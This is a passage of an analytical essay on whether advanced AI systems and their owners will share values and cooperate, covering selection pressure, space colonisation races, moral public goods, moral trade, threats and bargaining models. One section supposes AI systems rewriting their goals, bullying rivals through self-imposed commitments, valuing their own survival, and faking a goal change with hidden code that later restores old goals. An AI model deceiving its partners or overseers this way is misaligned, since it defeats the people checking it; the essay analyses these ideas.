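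If shared training caused the similarity, developers can also undo it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, including in situations the training hadn't covered. A government could use the same method with a party program in place of the assembly. China has required developers to build socialist values into their models since 2023, so the American tilt that Haslett and colleagues found in Chinese models may show that training data is hard to overcome. It may also show that officials care more about models' answers on Chinese politics than about their answers on divorce. As states come to rely on AI systems for government and defense, they will have stronger reasons to enforce the values they require.

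Even if two models had identical utilities, many conflicts would remain. Both may assign a high utility to "You receive a pet parrot," but if there is only one parrot, their preferences conflict. Two models that each place a high value on their own survival also conflict if they need the same data center to keep running. The comparison misses these conflicts because "you" refers to a different model each time.

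A similar problem arises when models work for someone else. Suppose two rival governments use copies of the same model to bargain over a shipment of advanced chips. The copies have identical values, including a strong preference for doing what their users ask, so each copy tries to get the chips for its own government.

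## Does competition favour cooperative values?

The mix of values in the world can shift without anyone retraining a model or persuading a person, because actors with some values can grow faster than actors with others. Suppose a group that owns 1 percent of the world's wealth reinvests more than everyone else, so its wealth grows by 3 percent a year while the rest grows by 2 percent. After 500 years the group owns more than half of the world's wealth, and after 1,000 years it owns more than 99 percent, even if nobody's values change.

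Competition favours whatever helps an actor gain resources. Cooperative values help when other actors can recognize them and have reason to reward them. When others can't tell a loyal partner from a disloyal one, ruthless actors may do better.

### Goals that don't pay

Assadi describes two ways that competition could produce a future nobody chose. One set of practices might win and then dominate indefinitely, which is more likely if technology stops advancing, because no new invention would displace it. Or competition might change what the actors want. Even if they could later stop competing and choose their future, they would choose it based on the values that competition had given them.

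Digital minds could change especially fast. Suppose one version of an AI worker spends 5 percent of its effort on poetry its owner has no use for, and another spends all its effort on the job. If the two start out equally common and owners copy each in proportion to its output, the first version will make up less than 1 percent of the population after 100 rounds of copying, which takes under two years if the rounds are weekly. Assadi compares such lost goals to the feet that whales no longer have. The surviving minds might enjoy their work more, or they might just be more afraid of doing it badly. Nick Bostrom has imagined an extreme case in which they would stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete.

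Selection is hard to notice today because rich societies can survive despite practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* describes the present as a brief "dreamtime" in which people can act on values that don't help them survive, and change history by doing so. If incomes later fall back toward subsistence, as he expects, people will be much less able to act on such values.

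Assadi adds that technology has recently changed so fast that by the time the institutions best suited to one technology have begun to spread, another technology has replaced it. This suggests that selection on institutions will matter most after progress slows, and less during the transition to advanced AI. Digital minds may be an exception, because owners could copy them quickly.

### The race for space

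A race to settle space could eliminate other goals even more thoroughly. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, gather resources and launch "seeds" toward further oases. Nobody can enforce property rights beyond the frontier, so each oasis goes to whoever gets there first. Hanson also assumes that colonies have varied values, make their own decisions and have been spreading for long enough that the fastest are in the lead.

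For example, suppose two groups fly 20 light-years between oases at half the speed of light, which takes 40 years. The Builders stay at each oasis for 10 years and then launch 1,000 seeds, of which 10 survive. The Rushers leave after 5 years, when they can launch only 100 seeds, of which 1 survives. After 9,000 years, the Rushers have traveled 4,000 light-years and the Builders 3,600. Each Builder colony has ten times as many offspring, but the Rushers have already claimed the oases ahead.

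The expected number of new colonies from each old one, if every surviving seed finds a free oasis, is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources available for seeds at launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive. At the very front, G falls to 1. If it were any higher, some colonists could trade their spare offspring for extra speed and pull ahead. The leaders therefore put everything they have into speed, and nearly all their seeds die on the way. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up, leaving large regions with vast unused resources.

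This outcome depends on the colonists failing to coordinate. The 1998 model assumes this failure, so it can't be used to predict whether coordination will fail. Hanson (2008) later says that which "personalities" prevail in space will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The 1998 model does suggest that any agreement should come before the first departures, since nobody can easily call back colonists traveling at close to the speed of light.

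### Copying the winning strategy

Colonists who want something other than speed can still act like Rushers until the race is over. A civilization that wants to fill the galaxies with happy people could expand as fast as its rival and start building only when there was nothing left to claim. Its ships would need to carry instructions for what to do afterward, but these would weigh very little. If this extra weight slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, the civilization would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years. The race would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach.

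Selection may also have few generations in which to act. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, while settlers who travel very far would go through few generations. Digital minds could also compare copies of their goals and correct errors, so their values need not mutate as genes do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reply in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" The reply relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that actors with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main worry is "locusts", actors that want to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose that burning up a galaxy makes the next voyage 1 percent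 faster. A locust would lose nothing it values by doing this, while a civilization that wants to live in the galaxy would have to destroy it to keep up. Over ten billion light-years, the extra speed would give the locust a lead of 100 million light-years.

Two civilizations that both want to use galaxies, even for very different purposes, would agree not to burn them. No such deal is possible with a locust, because it wants to burn them. The remaining option is to prevent anyone from creating locusts or letting them grow powerful, but Carlsmith is also frightened by how much control this might require.

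How much locusts would gain depends on whether colonists can defend the places they settle. One commenter on the talk gave about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and estimated that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, and it is hard to see what evidence could support such an estimate.

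Some of Carlsmith's other examples are less exotic. An actor that refuses to lie or stops to reflect may lose to one that doesn't. A civilization that has to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness that its rivals may lack. In each case, copying the winning strategy would mean giving up some of what the actor values.

### Selection for patience

Some optimists go further and argue that competition will make the future more altruistic than the present:

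1. Whatever an actor wants for the distant future, it must first survive, gather resources and defend them.
2. Actors that plan far ahead will therefore compete in much the same way, whether they want a universe of happy people or a universe of copies of themselves.
3. Selection depends on what actors do, so it won't favor one of these distant goals over another.
4. Selection does favor investing over consuming, so patient actors will gain influence and impatient ones will lose it.
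5. Most selfish preferences are about one's own near future, so they will lose influence to preferences about the long-term state of the world.
6. People's long-term preferences are mostly moral ones, and after reflection these will be fairly compatible.

The fourth step can have a large effect. Suppose two investors start with the same wealth and each earn 5 percent a year. One spends four fifths of the return and reinvests the rest, while the other spends one fifth. After 200 years, the patient investor is about 350 times as rich as the other.

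History hasn't looked much like this. Optimists reply that animals and most organizations don't work backward from distant goals, and can't reliably pass on their values. Children disagree with their parents, and a foundation gradually takes on the values of its new staff. AI systems that could plan centuries ahead and copy themselves exactly would have neither problem.

The first four steps are plausible for actors like these, but the fifth doesn't leave only altruists. A person who wants as many copies of themselves as possible to exist in a million years is both patient and selfish. A movement that wants to convert the world by the year 3000 isn't selfish, but it may be no easier for its neighbors to live with than a selfish one. The sixth step assumes that moral views converge on reflection, and the survey evidence so far gives this little support.

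Selection for patience could also weaken the argument that wealth makes conflict less worthwhile. People who are easily satisfied have little reason to keep investing, while those with linear preferences always want more. Some people with linear preferences would lose everything, because they also accept bigger gambles. But if those who kept their wealth came to own most of the world, further growth would do little to satisfy them. Patience can also encourage conflict directly. In the model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos, countries that cared more about the future were more willing to fight for a lasting victory.

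Selection may also be too slow. In the opening example, the group that starts with 1 percent of the world's wealth needs about 470 years to own half. If AI let that group's wealth grow by 60 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 30 percent, the group would need only 22 years. Even 22 years might be too long if one actor took control first.

### Changing one's goals to win trust

AI systems' goals might change without selection, because the systems might rewrite them. An AI system would normally avoid this, since a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones. But if other actors can see its goals, changing them may be the best way to achieve its current goals.

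Suppose system A could produce 100 units with B's factory and offers B half of them to borrow it. Once A has the factory, it would gain more by keeping everything, so B refuses and A produces only 10 units without it. Now suppose A rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 60 units, and proves to B that it has done so. Cheating would now be worth 100 − 60 = 40 to A, while giving B half would leave it with 50. B can therefore trust A, and lends it the factory. A ends up with 50 units instead of 10, so the change was worthwhile even by its old goals.

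Competition could push this much further. Suppose everyone prefers to work with the system that puts the most weight on being a good partner, and systems without partners don't survive. A system that gives this 60 percent of its weight will lose out to one that gives it 61 percent. Unless the systems agree on a limit, each has to keep raising that weight to stay ahead of the others, until the survivors care about almost nothing except attracting partners and staying alive. They might then have nearly identical goals, even if one originally valued paper clips and another valued happy people. This is a collective action problem, because all of them would have preferred to keep more of their original goals.

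Identical goals would bring peace if they were about the world as a whole, but not if each system mainly wanted its own survival. Competition favours the wish to survive, because systems that don't protect themselves tend to disappear. Loyalty would help partners cooperate, but two alliances could go to war even if every member was perfectly loyal to its own side.

The ability to rewrite its own goals can also help an AI system bully others. If it makes itself prefer getting nothing to accepting less than 80 percent of the gains, it can convincingly threaten to reject any lower offer. A system might also fake a change of goals by hiding code that would later restore the old ones, so its partners would have to keep checking.

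Competition need not make all systems alike either. Suppose pairs of systems meet to divide a prize of 10. Two passive systems split it evenly, and an aggressive system takes all of it from a passive one. Two aggressive systems fight, and each loses 7.5 on average. Aggressive systems do better than passive ones when they are rare but worse when they are common, so selection leads to a stable mix with 40 percent aggressive systems, where both types gain 3 per meeting on average. Sixteen percent of meetings then end in a fight, and further selection does not reduce that share.

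### Selfish and fair-minded learners

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) simulates competition between selfish and fair-minded ways of learning. In its main game, two players meet over many rounds, and in each round a player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. The players begin with random strategies and then try small changes. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. A fair-minded learner mostly keeps changes that raise the pair's total payoff when their payoffs are about equal, and changes that narrow the gap when they aren't.

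Two selfish learners usually ended up not helping each other, and only about 6 percent of such pairs reached full cooperation. But when one learner was fair-minded, most pairs ended up cooperating. Even if both players started by refusing to help, the fair-minded learner began to help occasionally, and then based its help on what the other did. Eventually, helping became the most profitable choice for the selfish learner too.

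McAvoy and colleagues then let the two ways of learning compete, with the more successful one spreading. If players had fewer than about 20 chances to adjust their strategies, selfish learning won, because fair-minded learners' early generosity had not yet benefited them. After about 60 chances, fair-minded learning won and could take over even if only 1 in 1,000 players used it at the start. Between 20 and 60 chances, the result depended on which type was already more common.

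Fair-minded learners needed to care about both the total payoff and equality. Selfish partners exploited learners who cared only about the total, and learners who cared only about equality ended up with equal but low payoffs. Selfish learning could survive in a few other games, where selfish pairs already reached the highest possible total but often split it unfairly.

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one that always came out ahead. People would have earned the most by cooperating in every round against either program. Cooperation began at about 31 percent and rose to 85 percent against the generous program, but only to 33 percent against the extortionate one. People facing the extortionate program seem to have given up money to avoid rewarding an unfair partner.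 The difference disappeared when people knew they were facing a computer, so they may not apply the same standards of fairness to AI negotiators.

These results apply best to pairs that deal with each other for a long time, such as two leading AI powers. In larger groups, as McAvoy and colleagues note, each player has less influence over the others and can't punish one cheat without also withdrawing help from everyone else.

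### When others can see what you value

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, let concern for others evolve directly, in a population that starts out entirely selfish. Each player values an outcome at

(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × the other player's payoff

where δ (delta) runs from 0 for a purely selfish player to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Players make rational choices by these values, but how much they reproduce depends only on their own payoff.

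Suppose two players get 4.5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Players then fall into three types:

- With δ below 0.1, a player always defects.
- With δ between 0.1 and 0.2, a player is willing to cooperate with a cooperator but defects against a defector.
- With δ above 0.2, a player always cooperates.

Concern for others spreads because it changes how other players behave. A selfish player gets only 1 against someone of the middle type, while an altruist gets 4.5. But no type dominates permanently. When there are no defectors, the altruists outgrow the middle type, whose members sometimes fail to cooperate with one another. Defectors then return and exploit the altruists, and the middle type recovers because it cooperates with altruists but not with defectors. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is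 less than 4, defectors take over.

The model assumes that every player knows everyone else's δ exactly. If a selfish player could pass for an altruist, it could collect 5 from each player it fooled. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge that uncertainty about others' values could change the results. Competition between AI systems is therefore much more likely to favour concern for others if the systems can inspect one another's goals.

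### What made people cooperative

Competition has already produced cooperative values in humans. Friendship and anger at cheats probably spread because they helped our ancestors work together, and other social animals seem to have similar drives. Diversity can also persist under fierce competition. For example, thousands of species of plankton compete for the same light and nutrients in the same water.

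Cooperative values seem to evolve only when no one is strong enough to ignore a coalition of the others, and when all parties can gain from trade, communicate well, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. AI systems could share information faster than people do and keep records indefinitely, so they might meet the last three conditions better than humans ever have. The first condition is much less certain, since one system or its owner might become far more powerful than the rest.

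AI systems might also cooperate without having cooperative values. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. A system that could work this out might cooperate only for as long as it benefited from doing so. If AI systems could monitor one another so well that they never gained by cheating, they would have little use for loyalty. There might then be more cooperation than ever, but it could collapse if the monitoring failed.

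Values that evolve in this way mainly protect those who can return a favor or retaliate. Carlsmith doubts that competition would produce kindness to the weak, and he expects human labor to be unable to compete once AI can do nearly everything better. AI systems could then cooperate very well with one another and have no competitive reason to include people. Humans would have to rely on owning the systems, or on having given them a concern for people that survives competition.

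## If actors share some values, will they cooperate?

Actors who share only some values can still gain a great deal by cooperating, but each may gain even more by leaving the work to the others. For example, most people would like extreme poverty to end, yet they spend nearly all their money on other things. Many would rather everyone gave a tenth of their income than nobody did, but still don't think it worth giving a tenth by themselves.

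The economist Milton Friedman wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that we might all be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did." Paul Christiano calls such a goal a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. People who pay for an ordinary public good such as clean air also benefit from it, but someone who wants better treatment for farmed animals on another continent may get no personal benefit.

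### A million galaxies

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses an example to show how much cooperation could be worth. A million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium," the paper's term for something everyone values, such as civilizations of flourishing people. Everyone has linear preferences for both, and values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

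If each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1, they value a galaxy of consensium at 0.001. When everyone makes copies, each person gets 1. When everyone makes consensium, each person benefits from all 1,000,000 galaxies and gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards without becoming less selfish.

But one person who makes copies while the other 999,999 make consensium gets 1 + 999.999 = 1,000.999, which is slightly better still. Whatever the others do, a person who switches to consensium loses 1 and gains only 0.001. If everyone reasons this way, they all get 1. This is free-riding, and it makes the choice a collective action problem.

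A group's size matters as much as its values. If n people agree to make consensium, each gets n/1,000, so an agreement among fewer than 1,000 people would leave them all worse off.

### Who pays for the shared good?

In a fuller version of the model, people also want food, shelter and ordinary comforts. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what they spend on these basics, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. The square root means that people soon have enough of the basics. They never have enough of the other two, and a dollar of copies is worth 5 billion times as much to them as a dollar of consensium.

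Forethought compares three ways of dividing and spending $100 trillion.

| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with equal shares, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with equal shares, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

After the single owner has spent x dollars on basics, one more dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to utility. A dollar of copies adds 0.025, so the owner spends $400 on basics, where the two are equal, and the rest on copies. The owner buys no consensium, because a dollar of it adds only 0.000000000005.

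When ten billion people act separately, each has $10,000 and reasons in the same way. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies, so together they spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on copies.

When people act together, each person's extra dollar for consensium is matched by a dollar from everyone else, so it raises $10 billion. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies, so nobody buys copies any more. People also stop buying basics sooner, at $100, where 1/(2√x) falls to 0.05. The remaining $9,900 per person goes to consensium, for a total of $99 trillion.

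If everyone acts separately, each person gets a utility of √400 + 0.025 × 9,600 = 260. If everyone acts together, each gets √100 + 495 = 505. But someone who kept buying copies while everyone else paid for consensium would get 260 + 495 = 755. All ten billion people would therefore vote to make everyone pay, though none would pay voluntarily.

The result also changes abruptly with the number of people. If there were only 4 billion, a dollar from each would be worth 0.02 to every contributor, less than a dollar spent on copies, so people would put nothing into consensium even if they coordinated perfectly. Forethought thinks people might value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and considers a few billion times somewhat plausible. These ratios are guesses about how people will value goods that no one can buy yet.

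### Why voluntary contracts fall short

Forethought's researchers first hoped that superintelligent AI would solve the problem by making contracts easy to write and hard to break. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and nobody can stop the others from benefiting from a moral public good. Unlike a port, which can charge ships that benefit from its lighthouse, a charity can't charge everyone who is glad that poverty has ended.

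An assurance contract is meant to get around this by making people pay only if enough others sign. If it requires every signature, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal cancels the deal. But one mistake or one stubborn person can also cancel it. Even if each of 1,000 people has a 99 percent chance of signing, the chance that they all sign is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The contract could instead require only 90 percent of people to sign, but then each person can hope that it will succeed without them. In one of Forethought's examples, 1,000 people can each pledge $1 to a shared good that they value at 1 percent of private spending. If 900 people pay, everyone gets a benefit of 900 × 0.01 = $9, including those who didn't sign. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own chance of signing, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds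 about a third of the time.

Larger gains make the contract more likely to succeed, but they have to be enormous. If 100 million people value the shared good at 0.1 percent of private spending, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time, but each person then gets $90,000 worth of benefit for $1. If they value it at 0.001 percent, the contract almost never succeeds, even though success would still be worth $900 to each person. Forethought puts the chance at 0.001 percent, although its equation gives about 0.1 percent. Each signature is so unlikely to decide the outcome that the number of signers usually falls just short.

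Organizers could pay signers a small bonus if the contract fails, but people could still hope that it succeeds without their money. Organizers could also match donations, but someone has to supply the matching funds. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that some one-shot voluntary schemes can't guarantee that everyone contributes. Schemes with many rounds, where people see who has already paid, may do better, but Forethought has spent less time looking for these.

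Advanced technology could create new ways to free-ride. If people can edit their own values, someone who expects an organizer to offer a contract to everyone who cares about consensium could stop caring about it beforehand. The organizer would then leave that person out, since they would refuse to pay, and the others would fund what that person used to want. Everyone has the same incentive, so there might be nobody left to sign. The organizer could prevent this by promising to include anyone who had ever cared about consensium, but the promise would have to come before people changed their values.

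### Taxes and social pressure

Governments solve the problem today by making people pay. Forethought therefore favors a future in which many people share power, and one or a few governments can tax them to fund goods they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute. But with taxation, a majority can make others pay for goods they don't care about, while goods that a minority wants go unfunded.

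People also contribute to win praise or avoid disapproval. Friedman thought that public pressure could be enough in a small community but much weaker in a large, impersonal society. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* similarly suggests that such pressure may work only among hundreds or thousands of people. Social norms are hard to renegotiate if they demand too much or support the wrong cause. Some donors enjoy giving for its own sake. Free riders miss this private benefit, so at least part of what these donors give doesn't depend on what others do.

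Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a more speculative remedy for free-riding. It applies Oesterheld's argument that if your choice is evidence of what distant agents will choose, you can't expect to keep your money while they pay. Forethought points out that this would give even a sole ruler a reason to fund shared goods, but only if the ruler accepted the disputed decision theory behind it. The compromise might also be unstable. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) notes that some cooperators can sometimes do better by leaving it as a group.

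### When people don't respond to the price

The $99 trillion result assumes that people buy far more of a shared good when cooperation makes it cheaper. Many people don't seem to behave this way. They rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought.

Suppose ten billion people with $10,000 each always give 5 percent to shared goods, whatever the price. They give $5 trillion in total whether they act separately or together. Coordination might help them choose a better project, but it wouldn't move any money away from private spending.

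Forethought acknowledges this but replies that linear preferences would determine most of what extremely rich people bought. That is possible, but it would require people to behave quite differently from how they do now. The model is better evidence of how much cooperation could achieve than of how much people would choose to cooperate.

It also applies only when values partly overlap, because people who shared all their values would need no deal and people who shared none would have nothing to fund together. The shared values also might not be good. One of Forethought's examples is a shared wish to punish wrongdoers excessively.

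### Trading across moral differences

People who want different things can also make a deal in which each helps the other's cause. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria, a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat, and Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind. Moral trade is trade that depends on such differences in moral views.

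Even direct opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and a colleague plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, both people would rather send the $2,000 to the charity Oxfam. They would still prefer this if each thought their own campaign was twice as effective as the other, as long as they thought a dollar to Oxfam did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

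Moral trade might therefore provide some of the benefits that optimists expect from converging values. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that if everyone cared intensely about one issue of their own and was indifferent to the rest, perfect trade could satisfy them as fully as complete moral agreement would. A vegetarian could agree to give up commercial software if someone who objects to it gives up meat. But such trades become harder to find when every issue becomes part of the same political fight. Two governments that see energy, medicine and space travel as parts of one contest would have the same difficulty.

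Pelc also asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they and a stranger were about to give $100 each to opposite sides of a dispute. About 86 percent would agree to send both donations to a charity they liked instead when the dispute was between Democrats and Republicans, and 73 percent would when it was about abortion. In a second survey of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, during the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83 percent accepted a similar deal, including 78 percent of strong partisans and 88 percent of moderates. The money was imaginary, so these figures probably overstate how many people would trade with real money, but they suggest that most people don't object to the idea itself.

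Respondents' most common worry was that the stranger wouldn't keep the bargain. Each side does have an incentive to break it. Suppose each opponent has $1,000 to give, and values a dollar to their own campaign at 1 and a dollar to Oxfam at 0.3. If both fund their campaigns, the donations cancel out and each gets 0. If both give to Oxfam, each gets 600. But someone who secretly funds their campaign while the other gives to Oxfam gets 1,000 + 300 = 1,300.

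Ord suggests that both sides could deposit money they would lose if they broke the deal, and AI may offer better ways to check and enforce promises. But even if enforcement were perfect, each side would also have to believe that the other wouldn't have done what it promised anyway. Paul might have been about to give up meat even without Victoria's donation. Likewise, a developer could ask for concessions in return for canceling a system it never meant to build.

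States already make some trades of this kind. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia agreed to protect land in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Such swaps are easier than a deal between equal rivals over AI, since Bolivia's debt relief didn't threaten anyone's security.

### Sharing the galaxies

The gains from moral trade could be largest when one side is easy to satisfy. In its earlier essay, Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Both would get almost everything they wanted. If they instead fought and each had an even chance of taking everything, they could each expect only about half as much.

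Two parties with linear preferences have much less to gain. Suppose one owner wants bliss, another wants freedom, and each has a galaxy that would be worth 1 if used only for their own goal. They could agree to build the same mixed society in both galaxies. If it was 90 percent as good as each owner's ideal, each would get 1.8. If it was only 40 percent as good, each would get 0.8 and would do better alone. Even a perfect mixture could only double what they had. For a hundred owners to gain nearly a hundredfold, the society would have to be nearly perfect by every owner's standards.

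Similar values can even make a deal harder. Two people who both care most about worship, but worship different gods, have little to offer each other if neither values a temple to both gods. Either could trade more easily with an environmentalist who didn't mind which god people worshipped.

Even parties who always want more could still make some trades. For example, one might prefer galaxies near Earth while the other cares only about how many it has. Or one might be willing to risk sending ships to a region that aliens may already occupy, while the other wants something certain. Forethought still expects the gains from trade to be small when each party has a very specific use for whatever it gets.

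The timing of a deal could therefore matter a lot. Many people today would settle for food, comfort and security, which require very few resources compared with those of a galaxy. Growing wealth could remove these easy opportunities for compromise by leaving people with only goals they can never fully satisfy.

### Threats

The ability to trade also gives actors a reason to threaten. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can offer to treat her animals well if he pays her. She can also threaten to mistreat many more animals unless he pays. A trade leaves both of them better off than if they had never met, but the threat leaves Bob worse off whether he pays or not.

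It can be hard to tell whether an actor does something because it wants to or because it hopes to be paid to stop. Ord warns that someone with no moral objection to meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. A state could start a weapons program for the same reason.

Threats that actors carry out could destroy more value than trade creates. Suppose trade makes 99 out of 100 galaxies worth 1 each to you, while someone uses the last one to carry out a threat against your values. If that galaxy is 100 times as bad as each of the others is good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out, because people who care about others and are unwilling to make threats may lose most of their resources to people who make them.

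Shared values can also make a group easier to threaten. In the million-galaxy example, someone could threaten to create a galaxy as bad as a galaxy of consensium is good. Each person would lose only 0.001, but the million of them would lose 1,000 in total, so together they would be willing to give up as many as 1,000 galaxies of copies to prevent it. Forethought expects people in such a group to be better off overall, by their own standards, than if they couldn't coordinate. People who care mainly about preventing terrible outcomes would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

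Nobody knows how common such threats would be. Researchers publish little about them, partly because the details might help someone make one. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem closely, and it doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would last.

### A handful of developers or states

An agreement is easier to police when there are only a few leading AI developers and major AI powers. Five developers can each watch the other four, and a contract that needs every signature is much less likely to fail than it would be with many parties. If each of the five independently has a 95 percent chance of signing, there is a 77 percent chance that all of them will. Friedman's point about small communities may also apply, since the leaders of five companies can notice and criticize what the others do.

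But each party also has less reason to contribute when there are few of them. With linear preferences, N equal parties gain from jointly funding a shared good only if each values a dollar spent on it more than 1/N as much as a dollar spent on itself. That threshold is a millionth for a million people, 20 percent for five developers, and half for two states. Shared goals that would lead a million people to fund something together might therefore have no effect on a deal between two parties.

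The outlook is better if the parties can be satisfied. Suppose a few owners hold equal shares of a total wealth of 10,000. Each has the utility √x + 0.01g, where x is what that owner spends on itself and g is what all the owners together spend on a shared goal.

| Number of owners | Spending on the shared goal without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 8,750 |
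| 5 | 0 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 0 | 9,975 |

Without an agreement, each owner spends its first 2,500 on itself and contributes the rest to shared spending. Five owners with 2,000 each therefore contribute nothing. With an agreement, those five do almost as well as a hundred owners. In this example, dividing wealth among more actors increases shared spending if they can coordinate and reduces it otherwise.

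These models are about paying for something, but much of what people want from AI developers and states is restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two. If four of five developers pay into a fund for safety research, the fund still gets 80 percent of the money. But four developers who hold back a dangerous system may achieve very little if the fifth releases it. Agreements to hold back therefore depend much more on including every important actor.

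States have an advantage over companies because they can tax. A treaty between two governments could combine the small moral preferences of billions of people while leaving only two parties to monitor. Suppose two states have 4 billion citizens each, with the preferences from the $100 trillion example. Citizens of either state would vote against a national tax for consensium, because a dollar from each of them would be worth only 0.02 to every taxpayer, less than the 0.025 they would get from spending that dollar on copies. They would vote for a joint tax, because a dollar from each of the 8 billion citizens would be worth 0.04 to every taxpayer.

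They might prefer to spend the money at home, though. Forethought considers a nationalist who values a dollar spent privately at 1, on the nation at 0.01 and on consensium at 0.0001. If a billion of the world's ten billion people support the same nation, the nationalist values a dollar from each of them for the nation at 10 million, but a dollar from everyone for consensium at only 1 million. Two governments could become very good at funding what their own citizens want, and if that includes a military lead over the other country, they would be better equipped to compete.

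## Will AI make it easier to share information and keep promises?

Fearon argues that two rivals who both prefer a deal can still fight because they hide what they know or can't trust each other to keep the deal. AI could help with both problems, but it could also shift power so quickly that promises become harder to believe. In experiments, language models told to look after their own interests cooperate far more when they can sign binding contracts.

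### Why rivals hide what they know

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, which would cost A 10. A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 5 or 25, and thinks the two are equally likely. B accepts any offer at least as good as fighting, so it needs 45 if its cost is low and 25 if its cost is high.

A can demand 55 and be sure of peace, or it can demand 75, which B will accept only if war would do B a lot of harm. Demanding 75 gives A an expected 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 40 = 57.5, so A demands 75, and half the time this leads to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

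B can't prevent this by announcing that a war would do it little harm, because it would say the same if the harm would be great. Fearon shows that in a model of this kind, such talk doesn't change the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state wouldn't dare do, such as mobilizing its army, which may itself start the war.

Revealing evidence of a military advantage can reduce that advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians thought little of Japan's army. Japan couldn't change their minds by praising its own forces, and revealing its war plans would have made winning harder. A government whose AI system can break into a rival's military network would face the same problem, because demonstrating the attack would let the rival fix the weakness.

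### When power shifts too fast for promises

Even if both sides know everything, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60/40 without fighting. But the first country's share might strengthen it, and it could then demand more. If its chance of victory rose to 75 percent, the second country would expect to lose another 15 percent of the resources soon after signing. The second country might prefer to fight at once, while its chance of winning is still 40 percent.

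Fearon adds that this kind of dispute leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power sharply. Countries can usually hand over land in small pieces, but they may not be able to hand over the most capable AI model that way, since whoever receives a copy gets all of its abilities at once.

Commitment is hardest when one side is about to become much stronger whatever the two sides agree to. Suppose A and B dispute a resource that yields 10 a year for ten years. If they fight, each side loses 10, and the winner keeps the resource for the rest of the ten years. B has a 50 percent chance of winning today, but A is about to deploy an AI system that will cut that chance to 20 percent next year.

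- If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.
- If B waits, the most A can give it in the first year is the whole yield of 10. After that, fighting over the remaining 90 would be worth only 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 to B, so A has no reason to leave it more than 8. B gets at most 18.

So B attacks, even though an even split for all ten years would have given each side 50 instead of 40. A would promise that split today, but B knows that A could do better by breaking the promise next year.

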